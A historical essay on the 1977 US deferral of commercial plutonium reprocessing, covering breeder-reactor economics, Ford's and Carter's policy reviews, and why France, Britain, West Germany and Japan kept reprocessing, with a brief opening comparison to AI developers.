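# The 1977 US deferral of commercial reprocessing and other states' refusal to follow

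## Reprocessing, breeder reactors and the plutonium economy planned before 1974

In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from the radioactive waste in spent nuclear fuel. Plutonium can be used in power stations or in bombs. Carter hoped that if the leading nuclear country declined to use it as a civil fuel, others would too. France, Britain, West Germany and Japan went ahead anyway, while several states that Washington could press directly lost or gave up their plants. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now face a similar question about whether others will follow if a leader gives up a valuable but dangerous design.

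The plan Carter set aside was by then more than thirty years old and largely American. It was for a civil power system in which separated plutonium would be routinely traded and burned as fuel. Both critics and supporters came to call this a plutonium economy.

### How a reactor makes plutonium, and how a plant gets it out

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which splits readily when a neutron strikes it and releases the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly does not split. Light-water reactors, the most common power reactors, use ordinary water as coolant and run on uranium that has been enriched to raise the share of uranium-235 to four or five per cent. While such a reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes uranium-239, which decays through neptunium into plutonium-239. Plutonium-239 splits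 as readily as uranium-235 does. Every light-water reactor therefore makes plutonium in normal operation.

Some of that plutonium splits in the reactor and adds to the power output. The rest comes out in the spent fuel, making up about one per cent of what a light-water reactor discharges (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010, *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*). Most of the spent fuel is still uranium, and a few per cent is fission products, the fragments of split atoms. Their radiation can kill an unshielded person nearby within minutes, which protects the plutonium from theft for decades. Reprocessing removes this protection by separating the plutonium from the fission products.

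Chemists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed the standard method, PUREX (Plutonium Uranium Recovery by Extraction), in 1949 as part of the American weapons programme. Operators working by remote control behind thick concrete chop up the fuel rods and dissolve the contents in hot nitric acid. They mix the acid with an oily solvent, tributyl phosphate thinned with a kerosene-like liquid. The uranium and plutonium move into the solvent, and when the two liquids separate, almost all the fission products remain in the acid as high-level waste. Another chemical then changes the electrical charge of the plutonium ions so that they no longer dissolve in the solvent. The plutonium passes into fresh acid while the uranium stays in the solvent, and a final wash recovers the uranium. Operators convert the plutonium solution into an oxide powder, which workers can handle in a glovebox provided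 that they do not inhale it.

Cochran, Feiveson and their co-authors put the demand of the world's reactors at roughly 180 tons of natural uranium a year for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity. If an enrichment plant turns this into fuel with 4.5 per cent uranium-235 and leaves 0.25 per cent in the residue, the yield is 180 × (0.71 − 0.25) ÷ (4.5 − 0.25), or a little under 20 tons of fuel. At one per cent plutonium, the spent fuel contains about 200 kilograms of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civil nuclear sites, counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. So one large reactor discharges about 25 bombs' worth of plutonium a year. A plant that served fifty such reactors would separate 10 tons a year, and a one per cent error in its accounts could hide the loss of enough plutonium for a dozen bombs.

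People disagreed about whether this plutonium could be used in bombs. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that has spent only a short time in a reactor. Power-station fuel stays in for years, and some of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and emits neutrons. Defenders of reprocessing pointed out that these neutrons can start the chain reaction before the explosive charge has fully compressed the metal, making the yield low and hard to predict. The material also generates a lot of heat. Defenders added that a government determined to have weapons would do better to build a small reactor for the purpose.

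The defenders' physics is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than they wanted. Even a bomb that goes off at the worst possible moment can explode with a force of about a thousand tons of TNT, and in 1962 the United States detonated a device made with what it called reactor-grade plutonium, a test it disclosed in 1977. The point about purpose-built reactors is better, but it applies mainly to a government planning a weapons programme from the start, and much less to thieves or to a government that already has tons of plutonium in a civil store when a crisis comes.

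### Why planners wanted breeders

Early plans for nuclear power treated plutonium as an intended product. *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009) traces the idea to the wartime bomb project and to an April 1944 meeting at which Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and others discussed using fission to heat and light cities. Uranium then seemed so scarce that nobody knew whether there was enough even for a significant number of weapons. The physicists saw that some reactors, which they called breeders, might turn uranium-238 into plutonium faster than they used up their own fuel. Fermi predicted in 1945 that the first country to build a breeder would have a great competitive advantage.

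A breeder reactor depends on surplus neutrons. When a fast neutron splits a plutonium-239 nucleus, the split releases nearly three new neutrons on average. One has to split the next nucleus, and another has to convert a uranium-238 nucleus into plutonium to replace the one just lost. If uranium-238 also absorbs enough of the remaining neutrons, the stock of plutonium grows. Water would slow the neutrons and leave too small a surplus, so designers chose liquid sodium as the coolant. They packed the core with more than 20 per cent fissile material, usually plutonium, and wrapped it in a "blanket" of uranium-238 to catch the neutrons that leaked out. The real fuel is therefore uranium-238, which is 140 times as plentiful as uranium-235, and a kilogram of uranium might yield up to a hundred times as much energy as in a conventional reactor.

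Breeder reactors depend on reprocessing. A chemical plant must extract the new plutonium from their spent fuel and blankets, and the first breeders need a starting charge of plutonium that can come only from the spent fuel of ordinary reactors. Governments that planned breeders for the 1980s therefore wanted reprocessing plants in the 1960s and 1970s. Until the breeders arrived, utilities could burn the plutonium in ordinary reactors as mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides.

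The economic case rested on two forecasts, that demand for nuclear power would grow very fast and that cheap uranium would run short. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Updated (1970) Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program* (1972) gives both in numbers. The commission was the federal agency that at that time both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its analysts took over a projection in which American electricity demand still grew by almost 6 per cent a year in the 1990s, and they ran the power system forward to 2020 with and without breeders:

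| Forecast to 2020 | No breeder | Breeder from 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium oxide needed (million short tons) | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Price of the uranium then in use (per pound) | $50 | $27.50 |

At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the breeder was projected to save $21.5 billion, against development costs of $2.4 billion. Each year of delay after 1986 was projected to cost the country up to $2 billion.

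In the same study, a breeder that cost 10 per cent more to build than other nuclear plants lost about half of its benefit. With unlimited uranium at $8 a pound, the breeder returned 50 cents on the dollar, though the analysts ran this second case only as an outer limit and did not expect it to happen. Milton Shaw, who ran the breeder programme, warned in the preface against reading fifty-year projections as absolute forecasts. Demand for power and the scarcity of uranium both turned out to be far lower than the commission expected.

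The physicist John Holdren saw the weakness at the time. His paper *Uranium availability and the breeder decision* used largely the commission's own data and found that existing types of reactor could meet even the most enthusiastic growth projections through 2020 from known American uranium at $50 a pound or less, the price the commission had warned about. Holdren calculated that, in the worst case, this would add about a fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to electricity bills in 2020. His figure and the commission's hundreds of billions of undiscounted dollars can both be right, because the commission multiplied a small difference by an enormous volume of electricity. But a saving that small per unit disappears if the breeder costs a little more than planned, and there were already reasons to think it would. Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the Navy's reactor programme, had tried a sodium-cooled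 reactor in a submarine and dropped it in 1956 as expensive, complex and slow to repair. The country's one commercial breeder, Fermi 1 near Detroit, suffered a partial meltdown in 1966 and closed for good in 1972.

President Richard Nixon told Congress in June 1971 that the fast breeder was the nation's "best hope" for clean and economical energy, and he committed the government to a successful demonstration by 1980. The demonstration plant was to be built on the Clinch River in Tennessee. *Current status of the U. S. fast breeder reactor development program* gives its planned capacity as 380 megawatts and the utilities' contribution as more than $240 million, from about 350 companies and public bodies. According to Resources' *A Matter of Breeding*, the breeder took roughly half a billion dollars in fiscal 1974, out of an energy research budget of slightly less than a billion. The Energy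 Research and Development Administration, which took over the programme in 1975, projected 186 commercial-size breeders by 2000. GAO's *The Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program*, an April 1975 audit for Congress, called such projections optimistic and noted that the date of the first large commercial breeder had slipped by three years since 1969. Another 1975 document from the energy agency projected between zero and 80 breeders by 2000.

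### An American export

The United States helped spread these ideas to other countries. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) traces this effort to President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953. He proposed an international pool of nuclear material and help for other nations with peaceful uses, especially power reactors. In 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to let private firms own reactors and to permit the exchange of technical information with other countries. The United States sponsored a large conference on peaceful uses in Geneva in 1955 and helped found the IAEA, which the Soviet Union joined in 1957. By 1961 the United States had signed fourteen agreements on power reactors and thirty-eight on research, with thirty-seven countries and West Berlin. The Atomic Energy Commission's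 laboratories trained foreign scientists, including a visitor from the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre in Bombay.

The commission's ten-year plan of 1960 included work on reprocessing commercial fuel, and its 1962 report to President Kennedy declared that only breeders could "really solve the problem" of energy supply for future generations. Britain, France, West Germany, Japan, India and the Soviet Union all set up breeder programmes after the United States did. *Fact Sheet* (Schleede 1976), a draft that the White House prepared for President Gerald Ford, summed up what officials had assumed for years, that utilities would reprocess their spent fuel, recycle the plutonium in ordinary reactors and later use it in breeders, and that private companies would build and run the plants.

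Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company, opened the country's first commercial reprocessing plant in 1966 at West Valley, New York. In six years the plant recovered about 1,900 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 240 bombs by the IAEA's measure, and left 660,000 gallons of high-level liquid waste in an underground tank. The company shut the plant in 1972 to enlarge it. Frontline's *Presidential Actions* reports that the owners planned to double its capacity but gave up after regulators demanded a complete upgrade against earthquakes. They withdrew in 1976, and New York State took over the site. A clean-up that Congress ordered in 1980 has cost billions of dollars.

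General Electric had less success at Morris, Illinois, where it chose its own process instead of the government-developed one used at West Valley. Before start-up, the company concluded that the finished plant would not work as planned. It abandoned reprocessing there in 1974, and the building became a store for spent fuel.

The remaining plant was Barnwell, in South Carolina, next to the government's Savannah River weapons site. Allied-General Nuclear Services was building it to take 1,500 tons of spent fuel a year, which by the one-per-cent rule would yield 15 tons of plutonium, enough for close to 1,900 bombs. In 1974 the company was still constructing the building where it would chop and dissolve the fuel, and it had no licence to operate. It had not started on the units that would turn liquid plutonium into oxide and liquid waste into a solid, and Barnwell never reprocessed any commercial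 fuel.

In 1974, three years before Carter's announcement, the United States had no commercial reprocessing plant in operation. Bad engineering had ended the Morris project, and the cost of meeting safety rules would soon end West Valley. Fear of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, was not the reason in either case. An American president could still give up only a half-built plant and the large industry expected to follow it.

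### Enriched uranium and consent rights

The export trade also gave Washington leverage over its customers. Light-water reactors needed enriched uranium for as long as they ran, and the American government, with its three enrichment plants, supplied most of the non-communist world. A country that fell out with Washington could be left without fuel for its reactors.

The supply agreements also gave the United States a consent right, under which a buyer could reprocess fuel of American origin only with American approval. The right still applied after the uranium had been through a reactor and contained plutonium that had not existed at the time of sale. Terms differed between agreements, of which there were about thirty by 1976, by Schleede's count, including one with the IAEA and one with Euratom, the nuclear community of western European states. Frontline notes that the government decided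 on reprocessing requests from Japan and the Euratom countries case by case until 1982, when President Reagan granted broader approvals. Much of the consent right's force came from the American fuel supply, because a buyer that ignored a refusal put its next delivery at risk. The right had little force against a state with its own uranium, enrichment plant and reactor industry.

American officials had seen the usefulness of such holds early. Holl and colleagues report that the commission often preferred agreements with single countries to programmes run through an international agency, because they gave the United States more economic and political leverage. Eisenhower regarded American nuclear science and technology as "wasting assets" that would lose their value as other nations developed the same abilities themselves. By the mid-1970s this was happening. The American share of reactor exports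 had dropped from 80 to 55 per cent, according to Schleede, and France and West Germany were offering enrichment and reprocessing technology that the United States would not sell. In mid-1974 the government had committed all its enrichment capacity and stopped signing new orders at home and abroad. European suppliers moved in to take the customers it turned away.

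## From India's test to Ford's deferral, 1974 to 1976

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert. Its scientists had made the plutonium in a research reactor near Bombay and separated it in a small reprocessing plant of their own. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India called the test a peaceful explosion, so by its own account it had kept its promise to Canada. It had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and agree to IAEA inspections of their nuclear sites.

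India's 1974 test moved attention from reactors to reprocessing, though it did not settle the argument over whether power-station plutonium makes good bombs, because no power station had been involved. India could not have made its explosive without its small reprocessing plant, as Robert Fri, deputy head of the Energy Research and Development Administration, told President Ford in *Nuclear Policy Review* (1976). Fri also conceded that the mild US reaction had cast doubt on whether the United States would punish the next country to do the same. Senator Abraham Ribicoff was asking why the government had not responded more vigorously, and whether American material had helped to make the plutonium.

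### Reprocessing plants for sale

Since 1972 the United States had refused to share technical information about reprocessing, let alone sell reprocessing plants. But by 1976 France had contracts to supply plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany had one to supply Brazil with reprocessing technology and power reactors.

These sales made commercial sense for the seller. Carter's *Address to the Conference on Nuclear Energy at the United Nations* (1976) put the price of a power reactor at as much as $1 billion and that of a pilot reprocessing plant at a few million, so an exporter could include the plant to win the reactor order. The buyers had little civil use for a reprocessing plant. Carter estimated that one commercial plant could serve about fifty large reactors, but in 1976 Pakistan had one small power reactor, and South Korea and Brazil had none in operation.

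To stop exporters from competing in this way, Ford's administration convened the main nuclear suppliers in London in April 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The meetings grew into what is now the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The members agreed on guidelines on inspection, on protection against theft and on the copying of technology they had sold. In June 1976, the staffs of the Domestic Council and National Security Council reminded Ford that the members had not agreed to stop selling reprocessing plants. They also reported that Washington had pressed South Korea to cancel its French order and was putting similar pressure on Pakistan. Domestic policy was still based on the assumption that American companies would reprocess.

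Congress was losing patience. Since 1974 it had required the president to submit new agreements on significant nuclear exports for sixty days of review. In June 1976 negotiators from both houses accepted an amendment by Senator Stuart Symington that barred military aid to countries buying or selling reprocessing or enrichment plants without multinational control and full inspection, unless the president granted a waiver. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent licensing body, had final authority over nuclear exports because of an oversight in the law that created it. Its members were arguing over whether to require extra controls before approving fuel exports to Spain and India.

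### The Fri review

The review that led to the American deferral began in June 1976, when Robert Seamans, the head of the Energy Research and Development Administration, urged Ford to start a major reprocessing programme, open it to foreign partners and make it the centrepiece of a statement against proliferation. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, and his domestic adviser, James Cannon, agreed that Ford should probably make a statement but wanted him to consider other ideas too. In July Ford put Fri in charge of a review involving thirteen agencies.

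Fri reported on 7 September that the economic stakes were modest. Recycling the plutonium and leftover uranium could extend the fuel supply of existing reactors by half, but it would cut the cost of American electricity by 2 per cent at best. Existing reactors would not need the extra fuel for several years. Breeders did not urgently need the plutonium either, because the government did not plan to decide on commercial breeders before 1986. The United States could therefore postpone reprocessing at little immediate cost, unlike a country without its own uranium.

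At that point State, Defense, Commerce, the Federal Energy Administration and Seamans's agency all favoured accepting reprocessing as inevitable and trying to make it safe. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Council on Environmental Quality and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted the United States to oppose it everywhere. Fri himself recommended a position in between, which the agencies had not yet seen. Eight days later Scowcroft, Cannon and the budget director, James Lynn, sent Ford four alternatives with each official's vote:

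| Alternative | Abroad | In the United States | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existing policy | Resist the spread of reprocessing, with no major new measures | Encourage a private industry | None |
| 2. Accept reprocessing | Work much harder to limit a spread that will happen anyway | Encourage the industry and help pay for a commercial-scale demonstration | Commerce; White House advisers Friedersdorf and Marsh |
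| 3. Burden of proof | The same stronger efforts, with reprocessing only if safety, safeguards and economic benefit are clear | Stop assuming that reprocessing will happen; run the demonstration as an experiment | State, Defense, Energy Research and Development, Federal Energy; Scowcroft, Cannon, Lynn and three other senior advisers |
| 4. Renunciation | Strongly oppose reprocessing everywhere | Give it up and develop other ways to use spent fuel | Arms Control and Disarmament, Environmental Quality, Environmental Protection |

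The head of the Environmental Protection Agency had chosen renunciation from an earlier paper that lacked the burden-of-proof alternative, and he wanted to read the new paper before confirming his vote. The State Department's historians later printed the new paper as Scowcroft, Cannon and Lynn's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, and they note that Ford initialled the third alternative.

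The officials who supported that choice had different reasons. Scowcroft, Cannon and Lynn's *Nuclear Policy* (1976), the White House copy of the paper, records them. The State Department liked the burden-of-proof alternative because an experiment at Barnwell, the unfinished plant in South Carolina, would leave the outcome open. Seamans voted for it on the understanding that a vigorous demonstration of reprocessing would follow, and he warned that years of study and debate would do severe harm. Fri's middle course differed from accepting reprocessing mainly in who had to prove their case, and he had already told Ford that it cost about as much and could lead to the same result.

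Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the federal demonstration was the weak point. He argued that other governments would see it as a massive effort in favour of reprocessing or as an American attempt to capture the market. He also thought the renunciation alternative was too stark. In his view, the United States did not have to give up reprocessing forever, but only to stop promoting it with large subsidies.

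Iklé had made the fullest case for restraint by example in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *ACDA Position on Nuclear Policy Review* (1976). He told Ford that other countries "look more to what we do than what we say", and that federal money for an American reprocessing plant would undercut the effort to prevent plants elsewhere. He argued that the United States had enough uranium for every reactor it was likely to build in the next fifteen to twenty years, and that storing spent fuel cost considerably less than reprocessing it. Iklé believed that if Ford also directed American engineers to find ways of using spent fuel without separating plutonium, the United States could lead the world in the same direction.

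### What the advisers predicted

Ford's advisers wrote that even if the United States renounced reprocessing outright, it would be unlikely to dissuade France, West Germany, Britain and possibly others from going ahead with their current plans. A week earlier, Fri had named only France and Britain, on the grounds that both were already committed. The advisers did not repeat their warning under the alternative Ford chose, a conditional delay, although a government that would ignore a full renunciation had even less reason to follow a delay. They claimed only that this alternative would do more than simple acceptance to make other nations take the danger seriously.

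The advisers were more hopeful about South Korea, Pakistan, Taiwan and Iran. American restraint could make it easier to persuade these countries not to acquire reprocessing plants, because they could no longer complain that Washington was denying them something it was exploiting itself. The advisers listed this benefit under both the burden of proof and renunciation. Fri had written that it "would enhance" American persuasion, which the White House softened to "could improve" in its version. Both versions treated the American example as an aid to diplomacy, and nobody predicted that South Korea or Pakistan would follow it unprompted.

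They also expected that if the United States tightened controls abroad but kept encouraging its own industry, Brazil and Pakistan would go on with their plans for major plants, and France and West Germany would remain more willing to help others build them. Pakistan thus became the clearest test of whether the American example mattered, because the advisers thought it might be open to persuasion if Americans did not reprocess. But American officials were already pressing both Pakistan and South Korea, so any later retreat might be due more to that pressure than to the example.

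Scowcroft and colleagues told Ford that American leverage was declining along with the country's role as the dominant supplier of nuclear fuel and equipment. Fri reported that American companies had sold virtually no significant reactors in the past year. The government had still not resumed taking orders for enriched uranium, and State, Commerce, the Energy Research and Development Administration and Fri's group strongly believed that until it did, it had "very little leverage with other countries".

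Washington's remaining leverage did not always reach the countries that worried it most. Several senators wanted the president to impose tighter terms on existing agreements and cut off exports to any country that refused them. Fri found that a cutoff would endanger exports to Euratom and the IAEA, and possibly to Japan, Spain and Switzerland, but would put less severe pressure on South Korea and Taiwan. Customers might also switch to suppliers who did not impose such terms. None of Ford's advisers supported the senators' proposal. They preferred to negotiate for the new terms and to press as hard as agreement among the suppliers allowed.

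Officials who agreed that American power was slipping drew opposite conclusions. Guyford Stever, the president's science adviser, thought that a country unable to force others to hold back would have to set an example. A letter to Ford filed beside the comments of the Energy Research and Development Administration (1976) argued that American leverage depended on credibility as a supplier, which required a working reprocessing industry. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger favored agreement among exporters over acting alone. He warned that if Washington set strict new terms of supply and the other suppliers, many of them allies, did not follow, it would have to coerce them or risk its whole policy. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he supported a limited domestic reprocessing project, provided that the government called it an experiment and invited foreign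 participation.

### Ford's statement of 28 October 1976

Five days before the presidential election, Ford (1976), in *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, announced that reprocessing and the recycling of plutonium should not proceed unless there was sound reason to believe that the world could overcome the risk of proliferation. The United States would no longer treat reprocessing as "a necessary and inevitable step in the nuclear fuel cycle". Ford put avoiding proliferation ahead of economic benefit, and anyone who wanted to reprocess now had to show that it was safe.

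The wording became stricter in the last week before Ford's statement. Elliott's *Latest Version of a Presidential Nuclear Statement* (1976), a set of papers circulated by David Elliott of the National Security Council staff, includes a draft of 21 October in which reprocessing was not to proceed "until there is confidence" that the world could manage the risk. Ford's final text said "unless there is sound reason", which did not imply that reprocessing would eventually proceed. The draft also tied the delay to "significant economic uncertainties", while the published version referred to uncertainties without calling them significant or economic.

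Ford ordered the Energy Research and Development Administration to stop assuming that reprocessing would go ahead, encourage more storage for spent fuel and look for ways to use that fuel without separating plutonium. The agency suspended its programme to commercialise reprocessing while it studied the alternatives. Ford left breeder research alone. He did not ask Congress for a ban, so a later president could easily reverse the deferral.

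Ford called on all nations to refrain for at least three years from exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology or promising to export it. He welcomed decisions by South Korea and Taiwan to forgo reprocessing and offered binding commitments to supply reactor fuel to customers who accepted similar limits. In some cases the United States would also supply fresh fuel in return for a say in what happened to the spent fuel. Any country that violated an inspection agreement to which the United States was a party would immediately lose its American fuel supply.

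Ford acknowledged that no single nation, "not even the United States", could realistically hope to control the spread of reprocessing. American companies now supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports, by his figure, and the country had not had a monopoly on nuclear technology for nearly a decade. Elliott had listed this as a theme for the drafters nine days earlier, noting that "our market position does not permit us to dictate solutions".

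Reporters pressed Fri and Charles Robinson, a senior State Department official, at the briefing recorded in the White House's *Press Conference* (1976). One asked why Ford had not renounced reprocessing and invited others to do the same. Fri replied that there were serious questions about proliferation but also possible answers, and that the responsible course was to find out before making a final decision. When reporters asked repeatedly whether the new "evaluation" included a demonstration plant, he said only that it might. The experiment that Ford's advisers had voted for in September, over Iklé's objection, was now just a possibility. Fri had earlier warned Ford that announcing help for Barnwell before November "could be sensitive" because it might look like a rescue of the oil and chemical companies behind the plant.

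Robinson could not name a country that had agreed to the three-year halt. The State Department had consulted allies over the previous two or three weeks, he said, but had not yet made a definite proposal or sought a definite answer. He expected the Soviet Union to cooperate. The French contract with Pakistan and the West German contract with Brazil were matters between those governments, though Washington could object through diplomatic channels. Unless other suppliers joined in, he added, no amount of American "moral posturing" would achieve much.

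### Carter's campaign position

Carter had set out his own position at the United Nations on 13 May, before Fri's review began. He had trained as a nuclear engineer in the Navy and had once helped take apart a damaged reactor core at Chalk River in Canada. He said India's test had shown that a country with a reprocessing plant had the option of making weapons. He warned that by 2000 the world's reactors might produce more than a million pounds of plutonium a year. At 200 kilograms a year from each large reactor, producing that much would have required nearly 2,300 reactors, so his warning relied on the same forecasts of enormous growth that had made breeders look necessary.

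He called for a voluntary moratorium on the purchase and sale of national reprocessing and enrichment plants until the IAEA had finished studying multinational alternatives. He hoped it would cover "recently completed agreements", which would include the French and West German contracts. On this point he went further than Ford, who asked countries to make no new exports or commitments but did not publicly demand that anyone cancel a signed contract.

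In May, Carter was no stricter on domestic reprocessing than Ford would be in October. He wanted to delay the start-up of Barnwell until engineers had better equipment for guarding and accounting for plutonium. He suggested that if the need for reprocessing was eventually proved, Barnwell could become the first multinational plant under the IAEA and supply other countries with plutonium already blended into fuel unsuitable for weapons. Ford made no such plans for Barnwell, and he required proof about proliferation risk as well as economic need.

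The two men differed more over how much the United States should rely on nuclear power. Ford wanted the country to build many more reactors, while Carter wanted to keep its dependence on them to the minimum necessary. Carter was also blunter about the example the United States set. If Americans did not want developing countries to have commercial plutonium, he asked, "why should we be permitted to have it under our sovereign control?" He reasoned the same way about weapons, saying that the United States had little right to ask others to forgo them indefinitely unless it made progress towards reducing its own.

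At the October briefing, a reporter asked Fri how Ford's proposals differed from Carter's. Fri said he had never compared them in detail and that Ford had wanted "a policy and not a campaign speech". Cannon denied that the election had influenced the timing, though in September he and Scowcroft had told Ford of a strong rumour that Carter was preparing a statement on proliferation. Carter won the election on 2 November, five days after the American deferral began. No other government had publicly joined the halt to exports by then.

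## Carter's decision of April 1977 and how the example was meant to work

On 21 January 1977, his first full day in office, Carter ordered a new review of policy on proliferation. The order, outlined in the National Security Council's *NSC 15 Policy Review of Nonproliferation* (1977), gave officials until 28 February to reassess Ford's decisions, American policy on fuel, reprocessing and waste, and the bills then before Congress.

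An outside panel supplied much of the argument. The Ford Foundation, a charity unconnected to President Ford, had paid for the panel's study, and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research company, had run it. *Nuclear Power: Issues and Choices*, published that March, concluded that uranium would last longer than the breeder's planners had assumed and that recycling plutonium in existing reactors would save little if anything. This was close to what Fri had told Ford. The panel reasoned that the United States could therefore put off both reprocessing and commercial breeders at small cost. Americans could still build the plants if uranium later ran short, but nobody could take back plutonium that had already spread. One panel member, Harold Brown, became Carter's secretary of defense, and another, Joseph Nye, handled non-proliferation at the State Department.

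Carter accepted the panel's argument. *Nuclear Non-proliferation* (Carter 1977), a four-page order of 24 March known as Presidential Directive 8 (PD-8), set the policy he announced two weeks later. State Department officials understood one of its aims to be a smaller worldwide stock of weapons-usable material. The directive also required agencies to prepare four papers, covering highly enriched uranium, the separation and use of plutonium, the conditions for American nuclear exports, and a reprocessing plant that Japan had just built at Tokai.

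### The seven measures of 7 April

Carter (1977), in *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*, announced that the United States would:

1. "defer indefinitely" the commercial reprocessing and recycling of plutonium, and give the Barnwell plant neither federal encouragement nor money;
2. restructure the breeder programme to favour alternative designs, and put back the date when breeders would enter commercial use;
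3. move research money towards fuel cycles that give no direct access to material usable in weapons;
4. increase its capacity to enrich uranium, for customers at home and abroad;
5. seek legislation to let it sign fuel contracts with other countries and guarantee delivery;
6. continue to embargo exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology;
7. continue talks with suppliers and buyers, and explore an international study of the fuel cycle, along with ways to give other countries access to fuel and to storage for spent fuel.

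Only the first three measures called for changes to the United States' own nuclear programme. The embargo put pressure on other countries by withholding exports, and the remaining measures offered them inducements, so from the day he announced the policy, Carter was relying on more than example.

Carter did not ask Congress to prohibit reprocessing, and a later president could reverse the deferral with another announcement. Barnwell's owners could still try to finish the plant with their own money, if they could get a licence. Carter told reporters that breeder research and development would continue, with an effort to shift away from plutonium. A Senate bill that year set aside $333 million for this work, apart from the disputed money for the demonstration breeder at Clinch River, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1977 Voto de la Tarjeta de Evaluaciones* (1977). Some newspapers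 nevertheless took the deferral for a ban. *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*, an agency report of 9 April 1977 preserved in Papers Past, wrongly told readers that Carter had halted work on the breeder and "outlawed" the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel.

Carter went further than Ford. Ford's statement, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*, allowed reprocessing to go ahead if it proved consistent with American objectives abroad. Frontline reports that industry experts read this as a compromise under which a re-elected Ford could have let Barnwell proceed once it had a licence and adequate safeguards. Carter withdrew federal support without saying what would restore it. He also made the economic judgement that the country could run a successful nuclear industry without recycling plutonium.

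The immediate sacrifice was small because Barnwell faced public hearings that could easily have taken two years and, as Frontline points out, everyone involved knew the plant would be late whatever the president decided. The value of the industry expected to follow it depended on forecasts that Carter's advisers no longer believed. Other governments still believed similar forecasts for their own countries, so they could see the American decision either as a serious sacrifice or as a sensible saving that suited the United States.

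### What Carter asked of France, Britain, West Germany and Japan

When he presented the policy to reporters, Carter said of Japan, France, Britain and Germany, "We are not trying to impose our will on those nations," in remarks reproduced in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Nuclear Power Policy* (1977). He said these countries already had reprocessing plants in operation and had a "special need" that the United States did not share, because they lacked petroleum. He hoped and believed that they would join in "some worldwide understanding" of the danger of further proliferation.

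Carter's explanation of the fuel-supply measures shows that he mainly wanted to influence countries that could not yet reprocess. He said that more enriched uranium would mean buyers were not "required or encouraged" to reprocess, and that guaranteed contracts would remove the pressure to do so in countries "that do not now have this capability". He described the proposed international study as a way to share responsibility with countries that "have to reprocess". He thus publicly accepted that some countries would go on separating plutonium, and asked them to help stop others from starting.

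It is therefore only partly fair to say that the four countries refused to follow the United States. They did not reject a request to close their plants, because Carter made no such request in public, but they did disappoint a wider American ambition. In comments on the papers written in response to PD-8, the State Department wrote that the overall policy "must seek to discourage worldwide reprocessing and movement toward a plutonium economy". Frontline's later account says Carter declared that reprocessing should not proceed anywhere, which fits his officials' hopes better than his own words that morning.

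There was some agreement on the narrower request, to help contain the technology. Resources' *Limiting Nuclear Proliferation* records that France and West Germany both promised to export no more reprocessing or enrichment plants, though the promise did not cover contracts they had already signed with Pakistan and Brazil. France made its promise in December 1976, before Carter took office, so it cannot have been a response to his deferral. West Germany made its promise in June 1977.

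Carter also spoke as if Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai were already operating, which it was not. The Japanese hoped to begin tests with radioactive fuel that summer, and they needed American agreement to reprocess fuel of American origin. So while Carter said he did not want to impose on Japan, his officials were discussing whether and how to let the plant run. He also wrongly traced India's explosive to a peaceful "powerplant" instead of a research reactor, which made ordinary power stations look more directly to blame than they were.

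### How the example was supposed to change other countries' plans

Frontline reports that Carter described the policy as an example, although the word does not appear in his written statement. He did not explain in one place how American restraint would lead to restraint elsewhere. Parts of the argument appear in his remarks and his officials' papers, and the United States could act on only some of them by itself.

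By deferring commercial reprocessing at home, Carter removed the simplest form of the charge that the United States was hypocritical in asking other countries to forgo it. This was the part of the plan most fully under American control, since it needed no other country's consent. Ford's advisers had expected South Korea and Pakistan to be easier to persuade without the charge of hypocrisy. Carter told reporters that serious consequences could follow from "our own laxity" in handling nuclear materials.

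Carter's deferral covered only commercial plutonium, and the government went on separating plutonium for weapons at Savannah River, next to the commercial reprocessing plant at Barnwell. Countries without nuclear weapons also had a grievance that US restraint did little to answer. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises their right to develop peaceful nuclear energy and promises cooperation from the states able to give it. West Germany and Japan had joined the treaty on those terms. To them, a new rule against civil plutonium looked like a nuclear-armed state's attempt to restrict countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons.

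American practice was also supposed to show that nuclear power could do without plutonium. If the world's largest nuclear industry ran for years on fresh uranium and stored its spent fuel, other governments would find it harder to claim that reprocessing was unavoidable. The United States could produce this evidence alone, but it would take decades, and other governments were deciding in the 1970s what to build. They also had to believe that American experience applied to them. Carter weakened that case when he told reporters that the United States had its own oil and very large reserves of coal. According to Resources, countries with little energy of their own drew the obvious conclusion that only the United States was in a position to put the danger of proliferation ahead of its energy supply.

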